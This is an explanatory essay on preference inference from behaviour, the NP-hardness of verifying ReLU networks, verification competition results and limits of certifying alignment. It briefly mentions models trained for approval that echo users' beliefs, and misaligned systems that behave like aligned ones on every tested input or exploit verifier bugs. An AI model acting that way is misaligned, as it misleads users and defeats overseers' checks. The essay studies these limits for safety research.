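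Nobody has preferences like that, and a method biased towards small rewards wouldn't choose them. The theorem is about guarantees for every method that uses the assumed planner, including methods that return absurd reward functions. Assumptions about rewards, like assumptions about planners, can therefore help. For instance, Skalse and Abate note that a wrong discount factor may do no harm if only one step in the environment carries any reward. They also proved that a tiny change in the observed policy can accompany a complete reversal of the inferred preferences, but their proof uses the case of people who are almost indifferent to everything. In experiments they cite, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that a wrong planner can cause large errors and that a more accurate one reduces them. How accurate the planner has to be for the preferences people actually have is still an open question.

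A reward function learned in one environment may also lead to bad choices in another, as Dee's pill shows. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, found a similar limit for AI agents. In their example, an observer watches a medical AI choose between two treatments, sees the results, and assumes that the AI predicts those results correctly and chooses optimally. The AI then meets patients whose blood pressure is controlled by a second drug. The observer can calculate that the AI's estimate of one treatment's advantage over the other lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Without any data, it could have been anywhere from −1 to 1. The new range is narrower, but it still includes both negative and positive values, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

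One can also assume that people get better at choosing. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. It first assumes only that the person's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. An observer who predicts the person's latest choice then does almost as well as the person. But for every method of inferring the full reward function, there is some learner for whom the average error never disappears. For example, someone who settles on thrillers may never reveal whether comedies come second or last. The observer can do better if the person becomes noisily rational, because they then keep trying every kind of film, and how often they choose each kind shows how much they like it.

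This doesn't help with Ann, whose lapses are permanent.

### Evidence beyond ordinary behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows the person's whole policy, so further experiments add nothing, but information about the rewards themselves does help. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on tasks whose rewards they knew. For each of 1,280 tasks, the network received 100 recordings of a simulated robot arm and 10,000 situations labelled with their rewards. It learned to infer rewards from behaviour without a model of the planner. The researchers then gave it recordings of new tasks, trained a robot on the rewards it inferred, and scored how close the robot came to the goal on a scale from 0 (the starting distance) to 1 (reaching the goal).

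In one test, the recorded arm reached towards the place where an object should go without ever picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, against 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards. Three methods that imitate the recorded behaviour scored zero or less. In other recordings the arm consistently reached for the wrong place, such as the mirror image of the goal, and the network still inferred nearly optimal behaviour. This resembles the case of a person who does the opposite of what they want, whose preferences we can learn from examples with known rewards but never from behaviour alone.

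Schwarzer and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, their method does as well as the available behaviour allows. The proof assumes that people behave the same way when the method is in use as they did during training. In practice the method can need a lot of data. The score on the harder of two tasks, with misleading recordings, fell from 0.78 to 0.02 when the network had only 80 tasks and 100 labelled situations for each. When the labels missed some regions, the inferred rewards sometimes had false peaks that a robot could exploit.

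The rewards in these experiments came from a simulator. With people, an experimenter would have to supply them, for example by telling volunteers to win a game and counting winning as the reward. The experimenter would then have to assume that the volunteers want to win and that they make the same kinds of mistakes in everyday choices, such as what to have for lunch, as they do in the game. Using known rewards replaces a theory of human error with these two assumptions, which are easier to believe but could also be false.

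Real observers don't know a person's whole policy, so experiments can give them new evidence. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied simulated users who repeatedly choose between slot machines while an observer sees the choices but not the payouts. Some users have a fixed bias. Suppose Eve notices only half of her wins. A machine that pays out 80 per cent of the time then looks to her like one that pays out 40 per cent, so she plays exactly like someone who notices every win on a machine that does pay out 40 per cent. No analysis of her choices can distinguish the two cases. The classifiers that Biechy and colleagues trained were right 50.0 per cent of the time, the same as guessing.

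Other simulated users have confirmation bias. The more confident they are that a machine is good, the more often they mistake its losses for wins, so they can get stuck on a bad machine forever. In one simulation, their shortfall after 1,000 rounds, compared with always playing the best machine, was 17 times that of an unbiased user.

The observer can expose this bias by making a machine pay nothing for several rounds. An unbiased user gives up on it, but a biased one keeps playing. The test separated the two types almost completely within 16 rounds when the observer could force the user to stay on the machine, and within 27 when it could not. The same test cannot distinguish Eve from the clear-sighted person she resembles, because both see a loss as a loss and react alike. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would expose fixed biases that make a user see some losses as wins,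 and whether ordinary observation is enough to detect confirmation bias.

These tests also depend on assumptions about the planner. The observer knows how users update their beliefs and choose machines, and only has to decide whether a particular distortion is present. Without these assumptions, a user who sticks with a losing machine might just like it. Biechy and colleagues also did not test their interventions on people. They say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited in practice, and that forcing 16 failures in a row would badly frustrate users, lose their trust or make them give up.

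### Asking people what they want

Asking Ann whether she prefers salad makes the problem milder but doesn't remove it. By Armstrong and Mindermann's standard, her answer is more behaviour, and a planner that makes her say the opposite of what she wants fits it perfectly. But interpreting her answer requires only the assumption that people usually tell the truth about what they like to eat, whereas interpreting why she eats cake requires a theory of willpower.

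Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, list the assumptions that link different kinds of evidence to rewards. Suppose Ann says that she prefers a week with two salads to a week with two cakes. If we assume her answer is accurate, it excludes every reward function that gives the cakes a higher total. If we assume her answers are noisy, how often she would give this one indicates how much more the salads are worth, and 88 per cent of the time would mean 2 points more. Combining several kinds of evidence leaves only the reward functions that fit them all. This can narrow the possibilities quickly, but if one of the assumptions is wrong, it can exclude the true reward function.

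The links can be systematically wrong. Companies train language models on people's judgements of which answers are better, and Biechy and colleagues point out that models trained to gain approval learn to repeat what users already believe. If users approve of those answers, collecting more of their judgements won't correct the error.

Written language also contains evidence that is missing from one person's choices. People have written a great deal about weakness of will, so an AI that has learned from their writing can predict that most of them would see Ann as someone who wants salad and sometimes lapses. If Armstrong is right that preferences are an interpretation humans share, the AI can learn that interpretation from the text. It still needs a normative assumption that it should act on the interpretation, but this one assumption replaces a separate one for every bias. The assumption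 stops helping where people disagree about what is rational, and in situations so new that nobody has judged them.

### Following instructions

An AI that orders the lunch it is told to order doesn't need to know whether its user is Ann or Ben, so perhaps an aligned AI doesn't have to learn preferences at all. Developers already rely heavily on instructions. OpenAI's formal framework for how its models should behave is the Model Spec (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). A revised version, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Under this version, models should normally take instructions as the best guide to what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets and under human oversight.

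To learn what someone values from an instruction, a model has to interpret it. To know that "Get me some lunch" doesn't mean "take a colleague's sandwich", the model needs some idea of what the speaker wants. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi grants that language models are good at "do what I mean" and that it helps, but doubts that it ultimately solves the long-term problems.

The objection is correct, but following an instruction usually takes much less knowledge than inferring a whole reward function. To order someone lunch, an AI only needs to know what people ordinarily mean by a few words and what they ordinarily object to. The difficulty returns when instructions conflict. Suppose Ann says on Sunday, "Order me salad on Friday, whatever I tell you then", and on Friday she asks for cake. An AI could always follow the latest instruction, which requires no theory of rationality.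 Ann then gets cake, although salad would be better by her own values. The AI has done what Ann intends on Friday but not what she wants, so whether it is aligned depends on whether alignment means doing what people intend or what they want.

An AI that stays correctable needs to know even less, because it only has to recognise when someone is telling it to stop or change course. People can then correct its mistakes about their preferences, provided they notice them and can still undo the damage. An AI can also act cautiously while unsure. Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the action whose worst result, over all the reward functions that still fit the evidence, is least bad. For an AI that can't tell Ann from Ben, this means tossing a coin for each lunch. They acknowledge that in some problems even this choice is too risky, and the AI needs more evidence before it acts.

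These approaches work best when tasks are short and mistakes do little harm. If someone asks an AI to run a company for a year, the instruction leaves almost every decision unspecified, and many corrections would come too late. The AI would have to rely on its own model of what the owner wants. Nobody has established how accurate that model would need to be, or how people could check it in situations they have never had to judge.

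## Why verifying neural networks is NP-hard

Nobody can test an AI in every situation it might meet, but with a neural network it is possible in principle to prove that no situation of a given kind leads to a bad output. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. It proved, for instance, that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close enough and on a collision course. The paper also states that the general problem is NP-complete, so no method can solve it quickly for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

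### The reachability problem

A neural network turns a list of numbers into another list of numbers, layer by layer. Each node multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds them up and adds a constant. Many nodes then apply a function called ReLU to the sum s:

ReLU(s) = max(0, s).

A ReLU passes a positive sum through unchanged (it is "on") and replaces a negative sum with 0 (it is "off"). Without a step like this, any number of layers would amount to a single weighted sum.

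The reachability problem is to decide whether a given ReLU network has an input that satisfies one set of linear constraints and produces an output that satisfies another. A linear constraint requires a weighted sum of the input or output values to be at most, at least or exactly a given number.

A safety check uses output constraints that describe the bad outcome. For the aircraft, the input constraints limit the other aircraft's distance and direction to certain ranges, and the output constraints require "clear of conflict" to rank ahead of every other advisory. If some allowed input produces an output that meets these constraints, the network fails on that input. If none does, the network is safe on all the allowed inputs, even though there are infinitely many.

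### P, NP and 3SAT

Computer scientists usually count an algorithm as fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a fast algorithm. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has evidence that a fast algorithm can check, however hard the evidence is to find. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give us a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that also belongs to NP is NP-complete.

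Every problem in P is in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P. If they are right, no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm.

One NP-complete problem is 3SAT. It concerns formulas like this one, in which each variable is either true or false:

(x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or x₃).

Each bracket is a clause with three terms, and a formula can have any number of clauses and variables. The problem is to decide whether some way of setting the variables to true or false makes every clause true. Checking a proposed setting is easy. Finding one that works is also easy in this example, because six of the eight possible settings do, but a formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings.

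Reachability is NP-hard if we can quickly turn any 3SAT formula into a network with constraints, in such a way that the answer to the reachability problem is yes exactly when the formula can be made true. A fast algorithm for verifying networks would then give us a fast way to solve 3SAT, and therefore every other problem in NP.

### A network that computes a formula

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Small pieces of network, which Katz and colleagues call gadgets, can then do the work of "not", "or" and "and":

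- not(x) = 1 − x
- or(a, b, c) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)
- and(y₁, …, yₘ) = y₁ + … + yₘ

If all three terms of a clause are 0, the ReLU in the "or" gadget receives 1, and the gadget outputs 0. If at least one term is 1, the ReLU receives 0 or less, and the gadget outputs 1. Without the ReLU, a clause with three true terms would count as 3 and could make up for false clauses. The "and" gadget counts the true clauses, so an output constraint must require the count to equal m, the number of clauses.

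For the formula above, the "not" and "or" gadgets combine into

y = [1 − ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂)] + [1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃)],

and the output constraint is y = 2. The table shows what the network computes for three inputs.

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | First clause | Second clause | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 − ReLU(0) = 1 | 1 − ReLU(0) = 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1 | 1 − ReLU(1) = 0 | 1 |
| ½, ½, ½ | 1 − ReLU(−½) = 1 | 1 − ReLU(−½) = 1 | 2 |

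The choice 1, 0, 1 makes the formula true and meets the constraint, while 1, 0, 0 makes the second clause false and violates it. The last row is a problem because a network accepts any real number as input, including ½, which is neither true nor false. Setting every input to ½ would meet the constraint for every 3SAT formula, even contradictory ones, since "not" turns ½ into ½ and three halves add up to more than 1. Linear constraints on the input can't exclude this point, because any that allow all zeros and all ones also allow the point halfway between them.

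The construction therefore needs another gadget, one for each variable:

bool(x) = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½.

The two ReLUs add up to the distance between x and ½. The gadget outputs 0 only when this distance is exactly ½, that is, when x is 0 or 1. At x = ½ it outputs −½. For each variable, the network also outputs bool(x), and the output constraints require all of these values to be 0. Every input that meets these constraints therefore assigns true or false to each variable, and it gives y = m exactly when that assignment makes the formula true.

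A formula with n variables and m clauses needs 2n + m ReLUs, so the example needs 8, and a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs 600. Writing the network down takes little time. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) gives this version of the proof, and the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) also present it.

### The gap in the original proof

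Katz and colleagues had used a different gadget to keep inputs near 0 or 1. It computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for some very small ε, and the output constraints require the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange pointed out that the gadget accepts every x between 0 and 1, not only values within ε of 0 or 1, as Katz and colleagues had written. When x is between ε and 1 − ε, both ReLUs output 0, and the constraint allows a sum of 0. The input with ½ everywhere therefore passes, and the original construction gives the answer yes for every formula.

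The theorem still holds, because a better gadget is enough to repair the proof. Katz and colleagues published a different repair in a longer version of their paper in 2021. Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the other half of the proof, which is supposed to show that reachability is in NP.

### Which ReLUs are on

If the answer to a reachability problem is yes, the obvious evidence is an input that meets the constraints, because anyone can check it by running the network. The evidence counts only if it is short, but the inputs are real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Katz and colleagues used this argument without showing that a short input always exists.

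Sälzer and Lange used different evidence, a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Their first version, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), explains this for ReLUs alone. If a ReLU is on, we can replace it with two linear conditions: its sum s is at least 0, and its output equals s. If it is off, s is at most 0 and its output is 0. Replacing every ReLU leaves only linear equations and inequalities, and fast linear programming algorithms can find numbers that satisfy them, if any exist. We can therefore check a proposed on/off pattern quickly, so the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues were also right that a short input exists whenever any input does, because a solvable linear program with rational coefficients has a solution that isn't too long to write down.

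The on/off pattern also causes the difficulty. Each ReLU has two settings, so n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ patterns, and the simplest exact algorithm tries a linear program for each. For the aircraft networks, which have 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ linear programs. Many patterns can't occur. For example, the two ReLUs in a bool gadget are never both on, since x can't be both above and below ½. But each gadget still has two possible patterns, one for false and one for true, so choosing a pattern for all the gadgets amounts to choosing true or false for every variable in the formula.

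If a network has no ReLUs, solving one linear program is enough to decide reachability. If it has at most 10, solving 1,024 linear programs is enough, however many inputs and purely linear nodes it has. In general, reachability is in P for networks whose number of ReLUs is below some fixed limit.

Verification can also be easier when a network has few inputs. Suppose a network has two inputs and one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of 1,000 ReLUs. Each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of possible inputs, and 1,000 lines divide a plane into at most 500,501 regions. The pattern of on and off ReLUs is constant within each region, so about half a million linear programs are enough, instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. With d inputs and m ReLUs in one layer, the number of regions grows at most like mᵈ, as Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) note in *Complexity of Deciding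 Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*. This bound is polynomial in m when d is fixed, but it is too large to be useful for a network that takes in thousands of pixels.

An input on which a network fails is short evidence that the network is unsafe, but a safe network may have no short evidence of its safety. Most computer scientists believe that NP differs from coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" has short evidence. If they are right, then for any proof format that a computer can check quickly, and any fixed power of the network's size, there are safe networks whose shortest proofs of safety are longer than that power.

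### Small networks are enough

One might hope that the hard cases need deep or peculiar networks. Sälzer and Lange proved that reachability is already NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. For the example formula, let the inputs range from 0 to 1 and let the network compute

y = |x₁ − ½| + |x₂ − ½| + |x₃ − ½| − ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃),

where each distance |x − ½| is again a sum of two ReLUs. The three distances add up to at most 3/2, and they reach 3/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The other two ReLUs can only lower the total, by 1 for each false clause. So y can reach 3/2 only if the formula can be made true. The input 1, 0, 1 gives 3/2, the input 1, 0, 0 gives ½, and setting everything to ½ gives 0.

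Reachability remains NP-hard even if every weight and constant in the network is limited to 0, one positive number and one negative number, whichever two nonzero numbers are chosen, though these networks have more layers. It also remains NP-hard if each ReLU receives just one input, provided the network also has purely linear nodes.

Restricting the inputs to a small region doesn't help in the worst case, according to a later result by Froese and colleagues. They start from another NP-complete problem. Some points are joined by lines, each with a positive or negative weight, and the question is whether the points can be split into two groups so that the weights of the lines between the groups add up to more than 0. Suppose A and B are joined by a line of weight 2, B and C by one of −1, and A and C by one of −3. Putting B in a group of its own gives 2 − 1 = 1, so here the answer is yes. The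 matching network gives each point a number and computes

y = 2|a − b| − |b − c| − 3|a − c|.

When a = c = 0, setting b = 1 gives y = 1, and setting b = 0.001 gives y = 0.001. Shrinking all the inputs shrinks the output by the same factor, so if y is positive anywhere, it is positive at inputs arbitrarily close to zero. Adding constants to the hidden nodes moves this behaviour from zero to any other point. Verification with one hidden layer and one output is therefore hard even within a tiny neighbourhood of a single input. Engineers examine this kind of neighbourhood when they check that slight changes to a picture don't change its label.

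### What the theorem covers

The theorem applies to all algorithms, including those not yet invented, even if they have access to all of the network's weights. It is therefore much broader than Wantzel's theorem, which covers only ruler-and-compass constructions. But it is a worst-case result, like the no-free-lunch theorem.

The theorem is also about properties that someone can write down as linear constraints. Sälzer and Lange give the example of a network that looks for broken bones in X-rays. We would like to verify that it never misses a hairline fracture, but nobody can express "this picture shows a hairline fracture" as linear constraints on pixels. Bollig remarks that if we could write down exactly when a picture shows a dog, we probably wouldn't need a neural network to recognise dogs. "The system pursues what people want" is even harder to write down. So a fast algorithm for reachability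 would not by itself let anyone verify alignment, and the lack of such an algorithm rules out only one way of verifying it.

Verification may be even harder for networks that aren't built from ReLUs or similar functions made of straight pieces. Some use smooth curves such as the sigmoid, which involves exponentials. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proved that an exact algorithm for a class of such networks, however slow, exists only if the answer to a question the logician Alfred Tarski raised in the 1950s is yes. Bollig's notes from 2026 still list that question as unsolved. If one accepts answers that may be off by a small margin, an algorithm does exist, but the problem is still NP-complete, so allowing that margin is not enough to make verification fast in every case.

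The theorem implies that, unless P = NP, no algorithm is both exact and fast on every ReLU network and every linear property. Any fast algorithm will therefore give a wrong answer or no answer on some networks, but those networks can vary by algorithm, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular network is impossible to verify.

The theorem also doesn't show how common the hard cases are. The proof uses networks built to encode difficult formulas, and a network that learned to steer aircraft may contain no such formulas. Katz and colleagues expected their algorithm to be slow in the worst case, yet the longest run of ReLUs for which it had to try both settings was a fraction of the 300. Developers can also choose a network that is easy to verify, or accept a checker that sometimes fails to reach an answer.

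## Which guarantees about neural networks remain within reach

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and approves or rejects the network. It is sound if it never approves a network that lacks the property, and complete if it approves every network that has it. It is tractable if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. It is easy to build a verifier with any two of these qualities. One that rejects everything is sound and tractable, and one that approves everything is complete and tractable. One that checks every on/off pattern of a network's ReLUs is sound and complete, but it isn't tractable because the number of patterns doubles with each added ReLU. Verifying linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no verifier has all three qualities for every such network and property.

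*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that most AI research demonstrates what a system can do, while alignment research has to demonstrate what nobody can make it do. Safety therefore depends mainly on whether a verifier is sound. An unsound verifier may approve a dangerous system, while an incomplete one only rejects some safe systems, which wastes effort but doesn't directly hurt anyone.

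### Bound propagation

Suppose a tiny network keeps a robot in its lane. The input x is the robot's position, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right edge, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

is how hard the robot steers back towards the middle. We want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5, because harder steering would tip the robot over. (The true maximum is 1, since the two ReLUs are never on together.)

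The simplest method computes the range of possible values at each step of the network. Each ReLU receives a number between −1 and 1, so it outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is sound, because no position can produce a sum above 2, but it is too loose to prove the limit of 1.5. It includes the case where both ReLUs output 1, which would require the robot to be at both edges of the lane at once.

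A better method carries straight lines. For s between −1 and 1, ReLU(s) is never above (s + 1)/2, the line that joins its two endpoints. So

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The x terms cancel because the lines, unlike the ranges, keep track of the fact that both ReLUs depend on the same position.

If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier can split the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. For x between 0 and 1, the second ReLU outputs 0, so even plain ranges give y ≤ 1. By symmetry, the same bound holds for x between −1 and 0. In general, the verifier splits the input range, or splits a ReLU into "on" and "off", and computes bounds for each case. It drops the cases where the bounds prove the property and splits the rest again. Once it has fixed every ReLU in a case, a linear program gives the exact answer, so branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks if it can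 run for long enough. In the worst case it still tries every on/off pattern, but in practice it may drop most cases early.

### What verifiers can do today

Researchers compare their verifiers in a competition every summer. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a verifier solves it by finding either a proof or a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes 16 regular and 9 extended sets of instances, with networks that range from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular instances (95 per cent), 1,082 of them by finding a counterexample. The runner-up solved 90 per cent.

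The results for July 2026 are in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition had 24 regular and 6 extended sets, and some of the harder regular sets had been extended the year before. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of 3,373 regular instances (94 per cent). Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108 (92 per cent). The largest network still had 138 million parameters. The table gives some of α,β-CROWN's results for 2026.

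| Network | Parameters | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | the drone returns to a stable state | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | rewording doesn't change the label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | the advice fits the situation | 186 of 186 |
| Power grid predictors | 4,000 to 680,000 | predictions roughly respect the grid's limits | 68 of 69 |
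| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | tiny changes to a picture don't change the label | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | changes to some or all pixels don't change the label | 18 of 18 |

The difficulty of verification depends on more than size, since the verifier did worse on the small transformers than on VGG-16, a network about 2,000 times larger. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the transformer set excludes instances that simple methods could settle, while some of the VGG-16 instances change only a single pixel.

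The networks in one set encode random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, much like the networks in the NP-hardness proof. α,β-CROWN solved all 100 instances in both years. So networks with the structure that makes verification hard in theory can be easy to verify in practice, if the formulas they encode are not especially difficult.

Verifiers are also software, and a sound method can have an unsound implementation. In 2026 the organisers counted one of α,β-CROWN's answers as incorrect, and 94 of the answers from NeuralSAT, the 2025 runner-up, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, while no other tool reported more than 123. Those proofs may be right, but Kaulen and colleagues warn that this set is poor at exposing false proofs, because its designers had removed the cases with known counterexamples. Because of rounding,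 the same input in 2025 sometimes violated a property on one computer and satisfied it on another. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof with every approval, so that a separate program can check it.

### Language models

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are harder to verify because of a step called attention. The network gives each of K pieces of the input a score s and turns the scores into weights:

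weight of piece j = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K)).

Every softmax weight depends on every score, so loose bounds on the scores make all the weights uncertain. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives the tightest bound that a verifier can calculate from separate ranges for the scores. With K scores, the worst case always puts each score at one end of its range, and only K + 1 of the 2^K such combinations can be the worst. With this bound, 78 per cent of correctly classified pictures of a handwritten 0 or 1 could be certified against small changes, up from 20 per cent. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 per cent. A tighter bound would have to use information about how the scores vary together.

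*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports bounds for transformers with up to 265,000 parameters, which took about 54 seconds per example at the largest size, and extends its experiments to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. *BEAVER* (2025) reaches much larger models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, by offering a weaker guarantee. It checks for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic text, but only needs to cover responses whose probability is above some tolerance ε. Each prompt can have at most 1/ε such responses, because probabilities add up to at most 1. This limits the guarantee for long responses, each of which is very unlikely. If a model gives each word of a 1,000-word answer a probability of 90 per cent, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, far below any practical tolerance.

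A 70-billion-parameter model is about 500 times larger than the largest network in the competition, and frontier models are probably larger. They also work as agents for hours, so their inputs include whatever they come across. None of the competition's properties resembles "this agent never deceives its user".

### Alignment has no agreed formal specification

A verifier needs a mathematically precise property to check, and the set of sentence classifiers shows how hard it can be to supply one. Chatbots in the European Union must disclose that they aren't human when asked, so the designers wanted to prove that a network recognises this question however the user words it. Nobody can write a formula for all the ways of asking "Are you a robot?", so the designers generated misspellings and paraphrases of each question, turned every version into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box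 containing the lists. The verifier then checks whether the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN settled all of these instances, as well as similar ones about medical questions. However, a new paraphrase can fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

Alignment is harder still to specify, because whether an answer is harmful can depend on who is asking and what they do with it, and the network's input and output may not show either. People's preferences also conflict. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) cites a result by Qiu (2025) that no way of combining preferences meets several natural conditions of fairness and independence at once. It also notes that alignment objectives can be incomplete or contradict themselves. If a specification contained contradictory requirements,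 a perfect verifier would correctly reject every system.

One could train a second network to classify behaviour as aligned or not and use its output as the specification. A verifier might then prove that the classifier never flags the system's behaviour, but the proof would be only as reliable as the classifier. Today people can specify only narrower properties, such as a limit on steering or a password that must never appear in the output. An aligned system should usually have these properties, and proving them is useful, but a system could have all of them and still not be aligned.

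### One certified system is enough

Developers can still get useful guarantees about properties that people can specify, even though verification is hard. Suppose a developer trains 100 networks, 40 of which are safe, and a sound verifier approves only two. The verifier is very incomplete, since it missed 38 safe networks, but the developer can deploy one of the two with a proof that it is safe. NP-hardness rules out a fast verifier that gives the right answer for every network, but the developer only needs one network that is good enough to use and that the verifier approves.

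Developers can also train networks to pass verification. Training a network to pass ordinary tests is risky, because it may produce one that does well on the tests and badly elsewhere. With a sound verifier, any network that passes has the property, however it was found, although training could still exploit a bug in the verifier or a badly chosen property. In the lane example, such training would penalise the computed bound of 2 rather than the true maximum of 1, and so favour networks with tight bounds. A developer can also choose a design that is easy to verify. The competition includes "two-level lattice" networks, which have two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, and for which researchers have fast special-purpose algorithms. α,β-CROWN solved all 32 instances.

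Some of these guarantees cover every input that can occur. One set in the competition tests whether a safety property of a control system holds in every state within fixed limits, not just near some test examples. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved the property over that whole range for six of the twelve networks and found counterexamples for the other six. The networks are small, with only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

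Networks that are easy to verify may, however, be less capable. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained for certification. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, one of them labelled 83.5 per cent of the pictures correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the pictures, the label was correct and α,β-CROWN proved that changing each colour value by up to 2/255 of the brightness range would not alter it. With changes of up to 8/255, the two figures for the same design were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Classifiers trained only for accuracy label more than 95 per cent correctly. Even on the networks trained for certification, α,β-CROWN failed to finish within the limit of 1,000 seconds per property for 5 per cent of the properties.

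*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) raises a similar objection to making language models easier to certify with a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. The paper argues that bounding the whole network this way weakens the selective attention that makes transformers powerful, and that the certificates are too weak to be worth the loss.

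The loss of performance is a serious practical objection to certification, since a company is unlikely to replace its best model with a much worse one that has a certificate. But the objection applies to current training methods, and nobody has proved that a certifiable system must be weak. Some of the loss may also come from the certified property rather than from verification, because a classifier that has to ignore small changes may lose accuracy even if nobody verifies it. A developer could also certify a small filter that screens the inputs or outputs of a large model, though the guarantee would then cover only what the filter does.

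### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, uses two theorems to argue that no one can formally certify alignment over open-ended or unbounded inputs. She calls a system aligned if it reaches a certain value on a mathematically defined score, so she assumes that the specification problem is already solved.

- The semantic barrier: a verifier that is sound and complete cannot be tractable. For ReLU networks this follows from NP-hardness if P ≠ NP. For architectures that can simulate any computer, Rice's theorem implies that no verifier can be both sound and complete, however slow it is. Agarwal notes that language models with a fixed context window and finite precision are not such architectures, so only NP-hardness applies to them.
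- The statistical barrier: a verifier that is sound and tractable cannot be complete. It has time to try only finitely many inputs, and a misaligned system could behave exactly like an aligned one on all of them.

Together, the two theorems give what Agarwal calls a trilemma: no verifier is sound, complete and tractable, though any two are possible. Either theorem alone implies that no verifier has all three properties. The first shows that a sound and complete verifier can't be tractable, and the second that a sound and tractable verifier can't be complete. These conclusions are equivalent, and only the reasons for them differ. Agarwal considers the reasons independent, so in her view the second barrier would remain even if P = NP.

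### Which verifiers the second theorem covers

Agarwal illustrates the second theorem with a simple system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only when x is above 0.04 and at most 0.06. A verifier that tests no input in that range gets the same outputs from both systems. It has to approve both or reject both, so it is either unsound or incomplete.

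But θ is a number stored in the system. A verifier that reads it and compares it with 0.05 is sound, complete and about as fast as a program can be. Agarwal's definitions allow this, since her verifier receives the system itself and has a time limit that depends on the size of the parameters. The proof wrongly assumes that two systems with the same answers must get the same verdict, which is true only if the verifier has access only to the answers.

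The same applies to neural networks. Bound propagation uses a network's weights to bound its outputs over infinitely many inputs without testing any of them. If P = NP, a fast algorithm could read the weights of any ReLU network and decide exactly whether it has a given linear property. That would remove the statistical barrier for such properties, so the two barriers are not independent for verifiers that can read weights. If P ≠ NP, the trilemma still holds for those verifiers because it follows from the first theorem.

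The second proof therefore covers verifiers that can only submit inputs and look at outputs. This limit is severe for the many real evaluators in that position, including outside auditors without access to a model's weights and anyone who relies on benchmark scores. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* gives a similar result but explicitly restricts it to "black-box" verifiers, which in the worst case have to try a number of inputs proportional to the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of ten tokens.

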